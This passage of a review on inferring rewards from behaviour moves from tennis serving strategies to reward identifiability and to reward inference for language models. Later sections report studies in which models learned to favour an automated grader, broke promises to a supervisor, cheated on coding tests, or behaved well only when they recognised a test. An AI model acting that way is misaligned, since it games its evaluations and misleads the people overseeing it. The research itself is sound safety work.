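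These gains are probably too large. Suppose a server wins 65% of points whichever way he serves, and an observer estimates the success rate of each direction from 100 serves. The smaller records contain about that many for each combination of direction, side of the court, and first or second serve. By chance alone, the best-looking of the three directions will appear about 4 percentage points better than it is. Always serving in that direction would seem to raise the share of games won from 83% to 89%, but the true share would stay at 83%. The significance test has the same weakness because the best strategy is evaluated with the same estimates used to compute it. By those estimates, it can never do worse than the actual strategy, so some gain will appear even for an optimal server.

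Anderson and colleagues tried to address this by drawing 500 new sets of probabilities from the uncertainty around their estimates and testing the computed strategy on each. It still beat the players' actual serving. But the draws are centred on the original estimates, so a serve direction that looked good by luck still looks good in most of them. Choosing the strategy using half the matches and testing it on the other half would be more convincing.

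Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, analysed nearly half a million serves and found servers close to equilibrium, with men's success rates matching the theory very closely and women's somewhat less so. Anderson and colleagues attribute their different result largely to muscle memory. When they left it out, they rejected equal chances of winning the point for only two pairings instead of nine. Yet for all ten pairings, AIC was better when success probabilities did not depend on previous serves. They suggest that receivers anticipate the effect of muscle memory and cancel it out. Even so, their strongest rejections depend on differences in success that the data barely support.

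### What the servers seemed to believe

Anderson and colleagues inferred beliefs using the same softmax choice as in Rust's bus model, but computed W from the probabilities the server believes. They fitted three versions, in which the server tries to win the whole game, the current point or the current serve. Each version has 32 belief parameters and a temperature τ.

The same 32 parameters must fit both the directions the server chose and what happened after each serve. The inferred beliefs are therefore a compromise between beliefs that would justify his choices and his actual success rates. When the two conflict, the fit shifts the beliefs until the three directions look almost equally good, because a server who sees little difference between them has little reason to favour one.

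In the whole-game version, the beliefs become too pessimistic. They imply that Murray would win 58% of his service games against Djokovic, but he won 72%. Anderson and colleagues rejected this version for nine of the ten pairings because its implied share of games won was too far from the real one. They preferred the point version for four pairings, the serve version for three and the whole-game version for one, based on AIC. For the other two, a flexible description that does not assume optimal choice did better.

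Although the point version is preferred, short-sightedness has little effect on how often the servers win. With correct beliefs, servers who thought only about the current point would win 90.0% of games on average, compared with 90.4% for those who planned the whole game. Even servers who ignored the second serve would win 88%, well above the actual 80%. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers fall short mainly because their beliefs are wrong, not because they fail to plan ahead.

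The table is better evidence for this than the fitted beliefs are. Anderson and colleagues chose those beliefs partly to make the servers' choices look sensible, so it is no surprise that the choices are nearly optimal given the beliefs.

### The premises behind the inference

The conclusion about beliefs depends on three premises:

1. The server's reward is winning the game.
2. His beliefs have the assumed form.
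3. He plans correctly given those beliefs.

Players may care about more than the current game. *Rules create unequal rewards* (2026) argues that points won in a lost game are wasted, so an efficient player should win games in few points and save resources for later ones. This could explain why a player tries harder at some scores than at others. It explains the choice of serve direction only if some directions are more tiring, and the data do not include the speed or spin of the serve. Winning more points would also shorten the server's games, so a wish to save energy makes it harder to explain why he would pass up the gain.

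A server may also know about an injury or tiredness that the observer doesn't know about. Anderson and colleagues reply that their strategies use only public information and still win more on average, so a better-informed server should do at least as well. This reply fails if the server's private knowledge affects where he serves. Suppose his wide serve wins 75% of points on good days and 55% on bad days, while his body serve always wins 65%. If half the days are good, his best strategy is to serve wide on good days and at the body on bad ones, which wins 70% of points. In the records, his wide serves then win 75% of points and his body serves 65%. An observer would advise him always to serve wide and expect him to win 75% of points, but he would win only 65%.

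The researchers also argue that receivers would notice a lasting change in the server's condition and adjust, which would change success rates over time. They found no significant change between years, or between the first set of a match and later ones, but good and bad days could average out in those comparisons.

The model also restricts the form of the beliefs. A server's believed chances depend on the direction of the serve, the side of the court, whether it is a first or second serve, and whether he is repeating his last first serve to that side. They don't depend on the score, although allowing for whether the server was ahead or behind did not change the main results. They also stay fixed over the years, yet most servers changed their mix of directions. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the servers were learning or experimenting, in which case one fixed set of beliefs is at best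 an average of what a server believed over those years.

The observer also has to assume that the server chose the recorded direction. *A Markov process approach to untangling intention versus execution in tennis* (2021) finds that execution errors on serves affect the chance of winning a point less than those on other shots do. Anderson and colleagues add that their three directions are broad and their players are exceptionally skilled.

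They tested the planning premise only by comparing different assumptions about how far ahead the server looks. A server might instead know his chances accurately and still serve out of habit. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that researchers have done little to distinguish an inability to optimise from mistaken beliefs.

### Would the receiver adapt?

The computed strategy always serves the same way in the same state, so a receiver would eventually learn it. Anderson and colleagues therefore do not advise players to use it, and concede that the gains might disappear quickly. They also computed a mixed strategy that would be harder to learn, by averaging the best strategies for many plausible sets of probabilities. For Federer serving to Djokovic, the mixed strategy won more than Federer's actual serving but less than the unmixed strategy. According to *Predicting Tennis Serve directions with Machine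 Learning* (2026), professionals train themselves to use the same motion for every direction. This makes serves hard to read before the ball is hit, but a receiver could still learn from previous serves.

Adaptation does not explain why success rates would be unequal. A receiver who adapted fully would guard the most successful direction until it was no better than the others. Unequal rates may therefore reflect a receiver's mistake that the server has failed to exploit. Anderson and colleagues cannot check this because their data do not show where the receiver stood or what he expected. They regard a field experiment as the ultimate test of the predicted gains.

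### Wrong beliefs or unusual rewards?

Economists usually assume rational expectations and infer the rewards, as Rust did with Zurcher, so they must attribute any departure from the best strategy to the rewards. Fixing the reward instead lets the observer infer beliefs without the trade-off between beliefs and rewards that made the animal's costs uncertain at the food boxes.

In the earlier example, the wide serve won 67% of points and the body serve 60%. If a server uses them equally often, an observer who fixes the reward infers that the server thinks they are equally good. An observer who assumes rational expectations infers that the server knows the difference but likes serving at the body enough to make up for it. Both explanations fit perfectly if the only data are how often the server uses each serve.

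A liking for body serves and a mistaken belief about them predict different behaviour when the importance of the point changes. For a server who wins 67% of points, losing the point at 40–0 rather than winning it lowers his chance of winning the game by only 2 percentage points. At 30–40 the difference is 80 points. Someone who likes body serves for their own sake could use them at 40–0 with little effect on his chance of winning the game but should avoid them at 30–40, while someone with a mistaken belief would serve the same way at both scores. Anderson and colleagues used AIC to select a model in which serve direction depends on the score only through the side of the court. This slightly favours mistaken beliefs, but they did not test the prediction directly. A player who likes body serves would also serve the same way at both scores if he weighed that liking against winning the point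 rather than the game.

Telling servers their own success rates would be a more direct test, because a server with a mistaken belief should then change his serving and one with a preference should not. Anderson and colleagues point out that a growing business gives players statistical advice, which would be surprising if players already knew their chances. Researchers could also ask players what they believe, as Rust asked Zurcher about his fitted curves. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) reports an experiment with the men's team at Brigham Young University that studied the aims players stated. But testing the inferred beliefs would also require asking players how often they expect each serve to win the point.

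## Trained neural networks and language models: inferring what they pursue

Anderson and colleagues could fix a tennis player's reward in advance because professionals want to win. With an artificial agent, the observer may have the reward in writing, since someone had to specify it to train the agent. The observer can also copy the agent and test the copies in the same situation thousands of times, which nobody can do with a monkey or a tennis player.

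A trained agent may pursue something other than its training reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. An agent that wanted the coin would have moved the same way during training, so the training record fits both explanations equally well. Telling them apart requires testing the agent with the coin somewhere else.

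### The function of a recurrent network

Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, treated each neuron in a network as an agent that chooses whether to fire. All the neurons share a reward r(σ, x), which depends on which of them are firing (σ) and on the external input (x). The network maximises

L = ⟨r(σ, x)⟩ − λ Σᵢ I(σᵢ; σ₋ᵢ, x)

The angle brackets denote an average over time. I is the mutual information, which measures how much neuron i's state depends on the other neurons (σ₋ᵢ) and the input. λ sets the penalty on that information. When λ is high, neurons respond less to their circumstances, much as an agent with a high temperature does.

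Without an external input, the reward follows directly from how often each pattern of firing occurs:

r(σ) = k Σᵢ log[p(σᵢ | σ₋ᵢ) / p(σᵢ)] + C

k sets the scale and C is a constant that doesn't matter. A pattern has a high reward if each neuron's state is more likely given the states of the others than on average. Suppose two neurons each fire half the time and are in the same state 90% of the time. When they match, each term is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, so the reward is 1.18k. When they differ, each term is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, so the reward is −3.22k. The formula implies that the network's function is to keep the two neurons in the same state. If they fired independently, every term would be zero and all patterns would have the same reward.

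No such formula exists when the network receives an input, so Chalk and colleagues searched for the reward that made the activity most likely. They simulated eight neurons that received one of two inputs and earned a reward when exactly two neurons fired for the first input or exactly six for the second. They could recover this rule from the inferred reward, though it is hard to see in the neurons' individual responses. They could also use the inferred reward to predict how the other neurons would adapt if one died.

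Such predictions are needed to test the inferred reward because, like the most flexible rewards for the mice in the maze, the formula fits any network whose neurons update in the assumed way, even one with no function. Chalk and colleagues had to assume a form for the reward in a 12-neuron network, and tried three. All three came reasonably close to the true reward, but the one that depended only on the number of active neurons failed to predict how the network would respond to a heavier penalty on information.

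Chalk and colleagues simulated all these networks and optimised them in the way the method assumes, so they are favourable cases, as was the network trained on the two food boxes. They warn that their method could mislead if a real network is only approximately optimal.

### States and actions in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. The observer then knows the dynamics exactly, because each action adds its token to the text.

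But rewards for qualities such as helpfulness usually apply to a finished answer, so later work by the same group treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action. The problem then has a single step, and there is no Bellman equation to solve. The softmax formula is hard to compute, however, because it requires a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens.

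Observers avoid this sum by comparing answers from the model before and after training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to maximise a reward R, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the original model. If π₀ is the original policy, the best new policy is

π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, turn this round to get the reward, which with β written out is

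R(x, y) = β log[π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

If training made one answer ten times as likely and another answer to the same prompt half as likely, their rewards differ by β log 20, or about 3β. Z depends on the prompt, so the probabilities before and after training aren't enough to tell whether an answer to one prompt has a higher reward than an answer to another. The reward also describes only what training changed, because any tendency the model already had that training left alone cancels out.

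### Recovering a known reward

Researchers usually test these methods by training a model on a known reward and then trying to recover that reward from the model's answers. Joselowitz and colleagues made an early attempt with two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a linear score to the model's internal representation of a text, so that non-toxic text would score higher than toxic text.

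The recovered rewards correctly classified 84% of test sentences for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. When the original training had gone badly, the smaller model's recovered reward was right only about half the time, no better than guessing.

However, the observers had decided in advance to look for toxicity, since each round of fitting contrasted 50 toxic sentences with 50 non-toxic ones. Training had also reduced the larger model's probability of toxic output only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so they could learn little from its behaviour. Much of the 89% accuracy probably came from how they chose the sentences.

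Joselowitz and colleagues also found that eight of the 60 reward functions they saved during fitting had similarly high scores, even though some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. They consider this variety an advantage, because a developer can choose whichever function suits the next model. It is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know which one the existing model pursues.

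Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, dealt with this ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over rewards. They modelled the probability that the trained model's answer y⁺ is better than the original model's answer y⁻ as

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ · [φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)]))

which is softmax choice between two answers. Here φ is a list of numbers representing the text, θ contains the reward weights, and α is a fixed scale. The researchers divided the data into five rounds and used each round's result as the starting point for the next.

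For toxicity, the inferred reward was more accurate with larger models, up to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. For helpfulness, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's answer than for the original model's in only 73% of pairs, and using a larger model hardly improved this.

Bou and colleagues then used the inferred toxicity rewards to train new models. The model trained on the first-round reward learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive or broken-off text. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. A reward can therefore rank ordinary answers well and still be a poor training target, because training leads the model to unusual answers that the observer never compared.

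The distribution narrows over five rounds, which the researchers treat as evidence of falling ambiguity. But with this likelihood, more data narrows the distribution even if no linear reward describes the model. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. A linear reward almost guarantees a high correlation, since errors in the weights affect the reward more when the text's features are far from average.

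In *Learning from Failures* (2025), Patel, Bou and colleagues concentrate on the pairs that an inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They require a wider gap between the two answers' rewards in these pairs, and report that this recovers toxicity rewards better than standard methods. They also prove that the extra requirements leave fewer rewards that fit, but not that the true reward is among them. A trained model sometimes writes a worse answer than the original model by chance, and requiring that answer to have a much higher reward would rule out the true reward.

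Beigi and colleagues report the best recovery across several rewards. They trained Llama-2-7B separately on five known reward models. For each one, they taught a new network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contained four answers by the original model. The scores this network learned to give are the inferred reward. They agreed with the true reward on 84–88% of pairs, and the rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 or more for all five, which its own results contradict.)

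Beigi and colleagues also checked each inferred reward by training a fresh copy of the original model on it. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the copy's answers to those of the model it was meant to match 46–49% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. A method that learned directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model, reached 49.6%, so matching the behaviour is not strong evidence for a particular reward.

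The explicit reward is useful mainly because people can inspect it. Beigi and colleagues broke it down into features and looked for those with unusually large effects on answers that exploit flaws in the reward. In a model that had learned to write needlessly long answers, they found 22 such features, including restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. Given one exploitative answer and one ordinary one, a score based on these features ranked the exploitative one higher 88% of the time, compared with 79% for length alone. But they needed labelled examples of the exploit to find the features (they suggest about 100 to 500), so the method could miss an exploit nobody has thought of.

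All four studies use the training reward as the correct answer, so they show how well a method recovers a reward that the model has learned, but not whether it would detect that a model had learned a different aim. If a model had learned the equivalent of running to the right, a method that correctly inferred this would score lower because its answer differed from the training reward. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests another benchmark, based on models of how people infer one another's goals.

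### Pleasing the grader or the developer

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act the same way.

A simple model shows why watching longer doesn't help. Suppose a programmer's assistant can write a list in Python with either a compact "comprehension" or an ordinary loop. Let g be +1 if the assistant believes the grader prefers comprehensions and −1 if it believes the grader prefers loops, and let d describe its belief about the developer in the same way. Its choice follows

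log odds of a comprehension = b + w_G g + w_D d

where b is its own habit and the two weights measure how much it cares about the grader and the developer. If the two always agree, g equals d and the record reveals only the sum w_G + w_D. An assistant that cares only about the grader (weights 2 and 0) behaves exactly like one that cares only about the developer (weights 0 and 2).

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research therefore changed the beliefs. They taught one copy of a language model that the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers loops, and taught another copy the reverse. In the simple model, the log odds for the two copies differ by 2(w_G − w_D). The habit b cancels, and the sign of the difference shows whose wishes count for more.

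Changing only the belief about the grader would not be enough. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that the developer likes them too, so d changes along with g and the observer again measures the sum. In an early version of the experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional EU law in favour of comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree with it, and wrote comprehensions.

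The researchers trained each copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that treated the preferences as facts. They didn't put the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or suspect a test. The documents described what the grader and the developer wanted but never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

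They applied this method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users, developers and the fictional EU law. Their preferences among the other parties changed much less.

In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The researchers taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They taught the other that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The last two rows convert these rates using the simple model.

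| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believes the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Ratio of the odds | 2.1 | 68 |
| w_G − w_D | 0.4 | 2.1 |

The late checkpoint kept its promise far more often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though this copy also believed the leadership preferred a finished task. The same pattern appeared in a test that pressured the model to falsify a report.

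Much as in a parameter recovery check, Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained: one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader. Even so, a small gap in the grader's favour is poor evidence on its own that a model aims to please the grader.

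The method also detected a difference in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, which Redwood said had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

The trend across the o3 checkpoints is more convincing than the size of any one gap, because a bias in the documents would affect early and late checkpoints alike. If the earlier checkpoints already favoured the grader, a later one might show a larger gap only because it recalls the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations and found that none adequately explains the increase. However, the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and all the checkpoints came from one training run.

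The experiment measures the relative influence of the parties named in it, so it doesn't yield a complete reward function. It also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding further modification.

### How far past behaviour predicts new behaviour

Højmark and colleagues could observe the model under new beliefs, whereas Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can conclude about conditions that nobody has observed. They generously assume that the observer has unlimited data and knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and that the agent always takes the action it believes is best. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment.

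One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of all patients, 40% have naturally healthy blood pressure, and for them A always works and B works half the time. For the rest, each treatment works a third of the time. A therefore succeeds in 60% of all patients and B in 40%, so the AI chooses A. Now suppose doctors use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Will it still choose A?

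The data show what happens at healthy blood pressure only for the 40% of patients who have it naturally. Once the other 60% have their blood pressure changed, a treatment might work for all of them or for none. A's success rate could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and B's anywhere from 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both match everything the observer has seen. In one, A would succeed in 80% of patients and B in 20%. In the other, A would succeed in 40% and B in 80%. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict which treatment the AI will choose.

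In the simplest case, the observer can rule out B if

p m_A > p m_B + (1 − p)

where p is the share of past cases that already met the new condition, and m_A and m_B are the average outcomes in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The left side is the worst that A could do and the right side is the best that B could do. With the success rates above, 100% and 50%, the AI would be predictable if more than two-thirds of patients naturally had healthy blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever their general version of this condition fails for every alternative to B, some internal model that fits the data would make B the best choice.

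They also show that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI considers its own decisions fair or harmful. For the choice of treatment, the observer could run the AI on simulated patients who take the second drug. But that would show what the AI does in practice only if it acts the same way with real patients.

### Agents that notice the test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses agents whose policy, π(a | h, z), depends on the conversation so far, h, and on a signal z that they are being tested. The signal could be anything that tends to differ between tests and ordinary use, such as the style of the prompts.

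The methods so far assume that the agent would respond the same way to a given state whether or not anyone was studying it. If the agent notices the test, that awareness is a state z that the observer has left out, as thirst may have been for the mice in the maze. Unlike thirst, it may never vary in the data. Santos-Grueiro proves that when it doesn't, good behaviour under test can't identify a well-aligned agent, only a class of agents that behave well under test, some of which may behave differently elsewhere. The condition for ruling out treatment B can't be met either if every record comes from a test that the agent recognised, because the share p of untested cases is then zero and the condition becomes 0 > 1.

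To show that such agents can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when the prompt made clear that it was being evaluated. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied this. The example doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such models.

The proof also requires the agents in the class to behave identically under test, so testing could detect an agent that sometimes fails to notice it is being tested. If it recognised 99% of tests and misbehaved in the rest, it would have less than a 1% chance of passing all of 500 tests. Realistic and varied tests are therefore still informative, although no number of them would expose an agent that recognises them all.

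Some models already respond to signs of a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. An observer who took this at face value would conclude that the model was loyal to users. The researchers found no clear sign that models doubted the beliefs that the invented documents had instilled, but they warn that more capable models might notice those too.

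Santos-Grueiro argues that observers need evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples of such internal evidence from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Researchers also suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The Fable 5 result is better evidence of what the model pursues, because a model could be aware of its grader without acting on it.

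## Why the same behaviour fits many rewards

An observer with unlimited data can learn an agent's policy perfectly if the agent chooses exactly as the observer's model assumes and doesn't know it is being studied. Even then, infinitely many reward functions fit that policy, and some of them imply different behaviour when the agent's circumstances change.

### What choices leave open

Under softmax choice, the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference between their action values, so choices don't reveal the values themselves. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count the unknowns in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk unknown numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves one free number per state. In Zurcher's problem, with 90 states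 and two actions, 90 choice probabilities would have to determine 180 rewards.

One reward that always fits is r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s), as with the mice in the maze. To find the others, take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and set

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E is the average over the states that action a may lead to. At each step the agent gains the discounted h of the state it is about to enter, and at the next step it loses the h of the state it is in. Along any path these gains and losses cancel on average, except for −h of the starting state. Every action value in state s therefore falls by h(s), and the differences between them stay the same.

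Computer scientists call this change potential-based shaping, after a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues, and call h the potential. Rewards that differ only by shaping are observationally equivalent, meaning we cannot tell them apart from any record of actions in that environment. Cao and colleagues prove that, for a softmax agent in a fixed environment, we can get every reward that fits the agent's behaviour by shaping any other that fits. We get the reward τ log π when h is the agent's own value function.

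An agent that always takes the best action reveals even less about its reward. Its choices show which action is best but not by how much, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

### Two rewards that disagree in a new environment

An agent in state S can stay, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or move to state G, which gives a reward of 2 at the next step and then ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, moving has a value of 1.8. If τ = 1, the agent moves 69% of the time.

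If h(G) = 5 and h = 0 elsewhere, the reward for moving becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the reward in G becomes 2 − 5 = −3. Moving is still worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.8, so the agent behaves as before. Under the true reward, the agent moves because it wants what is in G, but under the equivalent one, it moves because it likes moving more than it dislikes G.

Then the environment changes so that half of all moves fail and end the episode with no further reward. Under the true reward, moving is now worth 0.9 and the agent should usually stay. Under the equivalent reward, moving is worth 4.5 − 0.5 × 2.7 = 3.15, and the agent should move even more often than before.

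| Reward function | Staying | Moving | Being in G | Moves when moving always works | Moves when half of moves fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 1 | 0 | 2 | 69% | 48% |
| Equivalent, with h(G) = 5 | 1 | 4.5 | −3 | 69% | 90% |
| log π | −1.17 | −0.37 | 0 | 69% | 69% |

The last row shows why a perfect fit is weak evidence for a reward. Log π is a cloned policy written as a reward. It gives every state a value of zero whatever the dynamics are, so it predicts that changing the dynamics will never change the agent's policy.

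The equivalent reward fails because it gives 4.5 for attempting to move. If it gave 4.5 only for arriving in G, moving would be worth 0.9 after the change, which is the correct value. Ng and colleagues added the shaping term to each transition in this way, so the best policy stays the same under any dynamics. But when every move succeeds, an observer can't tell whether the agent values the attempt or the arrival.

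### Restricting the reward

The usual remedy is to allow only a family of rewards that a few parameters can describe. Most potentials then produce a reward outside the family, which rules them out. The estimates depend on the true reward belonging to that family.

Rust assumed, for example, that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, point out that the cost may depend on the old engine's resale value, and so on its mileage. Suppose a replacement on the 1975 buses cost an extra $75 for every 5,000 miles on the old engine, or about $4,500 extra at 300,000 miles. The shaping formula, with h proportional to mileage, shows that Zurcher would have made the same decisions with this charge and monthly running costs that rose by $1.72 per 5,000 miles as with no charge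 and a rise of $1.71. The two figures are close because the buses cover the same miles whenever he replaces the engines, so the company pays the extra charge sooner or later, and with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 the delay hardly matters.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that when replacement costs can vary with mileage, Rust's data no longer determine how many engines Zurcher would replace if these costs rose by some percentage. We can't infer from this how wrong the forecast could be. A charge proportional to mileage would barely change the forecast, but a trade-in value that dropped suddenly at some mileage could change it more.

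Another restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. Shaping usually changes the rewards of two actions by different amounts, because they lead to different states, and a reward that depends only on the current state can't represent this difference. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains one network for the reward and another for the potential. Rawat and Rust explain that it recovers the reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic. In one test, a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs. A policy learned by imitation failed completely, but an agent trained on the inferred reward learned to crawl. The restriction is less suitable for people, whose actions usually have drawbacks apart from the states they lead to.

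Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. If two equivalent rewards give the anchor action the same value in every state, then h(s) = γ E[h(s′)] in every state, where E is now the expectation when the agent takes the anchor action. The largest |h| can then be at most γ times itself, so h must be zero and only one reward is left. In the example, it is enough to know that the reward is 1 for staying and 2 for G. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* instead fixes the average reward, which could come from separate data, such as the recorded outcomes of standard medical care.

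A wrong anchor doesn't make a model fit behaviour any worse. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. Entering costs 5, leaving brings in a scrap value of 4.5, and being in the market has a fixed cost of 0.5 per period. Researchers seldom have data on scrap values and often anchor the model by setting them to zero. Here they would infer an entry cost of 0.5 and a fixed cost of 0.95, according to the shaping formula with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 4.5 for being in the market. The resulting model predicts every entry and exit as well as the true one.

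The two models predict different effects for a subsidy that pays 20% of the entry cost. In the true model, the subsidy is worth 1 to the firm and reduces the share of time it spends in the market by 6.4 percentage points, because a firm leaves sooner when it can return cheaply. In the wrong model, the subsidy is worth only 0.1, so the predicted fall is less than one percentage point. If the true scrap value were higher than the entry cost, the inferred entry cost would be negative. Cutting it by 20% would then move it closer to zero, which makes entry more expensive, and the forecast would have the wrong sign.

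### Watching the agent in a second environment

An observer who can change the environment needs fewer assumptions. In the example, let d be the immediate reward for moving minus the reward for staying, and let g be the reward in G. When moves always work, the log odds of moving are 0.8, and when half of them fail, they are −0.1:

d + 0.9g = 0.8

d + 0.45g = −0.1

Subtracting gives g = 2, and then d = −1, which are the true values. Both equivalent rewards in the table fail this test.

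Cao and colleagues prove more generally that a softmax agent's behaviour in two environments determines the reward, up to a constant added everywhere, if the environments differ enough in their dynamics or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. It requires that no potential in one environment changes the reward in the same way as a potential in the other, apart from trivial cases. This usually holds if the effects of the agent's actions vary enough.

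If the condition is only barely met, the estimate of g is too imprecise to be much use. With 1,000 choices in each environment, the standard error of g is about 0.2 if half the moves fail in the second environment, but more than 5 if only 2% fail, because the observer then has to divide a small, noisy difference in log odds by 0.018. Cao and colleagues likewise note that the equations are sensitive to errors in the estimated policies and dynamics.

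The agent must also want the same things in both environments and know how the second one works. If it hasn't noticed that moves now fail, it will keep moving 69% of the time. The observer will then infer that g = 0 and d = 0.8, which would mean that the agent doesn't care about G and simply likes to move.

Observing agents with different horizons can provide the same information without a change in the dynamics. An agent with the same rewards but γ = 0.5 would move half the time, so d + 0.5g = 0, which again gives g = 2. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses this case. According to Rawat and Rust, a 2024 study by Yao and colleagues shows that experts with different planning horizons can reveal their discount factors as well as their rewards. This approach assumes that patient and impatient agents share the same rewards,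 which is doubtful for people.

A deadline can let an observer infer the reward from a single agent. If the episode is about to end, the agent has no time to collect anything in G, so it moves only 27% of the time, and the observer can work out d directly from that rate. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour before a known deadline determines the whole reward function. The reward must not change over time, the agent must be able to reach every state, and its actions must differ enough in where they lead. The observer also needs many short episodes, because one long record contains only one approach to the deadline.

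### Choosing the most informative environment

Some environments provide more information about the reward than others. If every move failed in the second environment, 1,000 choices in each would give a standard error of about 0.11 for g, roughly half the error when 50% fail. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a method for choosing informative environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain but the environment is easy to change. For instance, a robotics laboratory can easily alter an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration.

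The method measures how much a small change in the reward parameters would change the agent's best policy in each environment. In the example with reliable moves, raising g by 1 and lowering d by 0.9 changes nothing, so no number of demonstrations there can distinguish the two rewards. Shaping accounts for some of these blind spots, and rewards in states the agent can't reach account for the rest. The procedure has two phases:

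1. Observe the expert in each available environment in turn, until the reward estimate is reliable enough to guide the search.
2. Repeatedly choose the environment that, according to the current estimate, would reveal most about what earlier demonstrations left uncertain, then update the estimate.

After n rounds, using the inferred reward in any of the available environments causes a loss at most roughly proportional to 1/n, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. In an environment outside the set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the observer collects, because the new environment may depend on a part of the reward that none of the others reveals.

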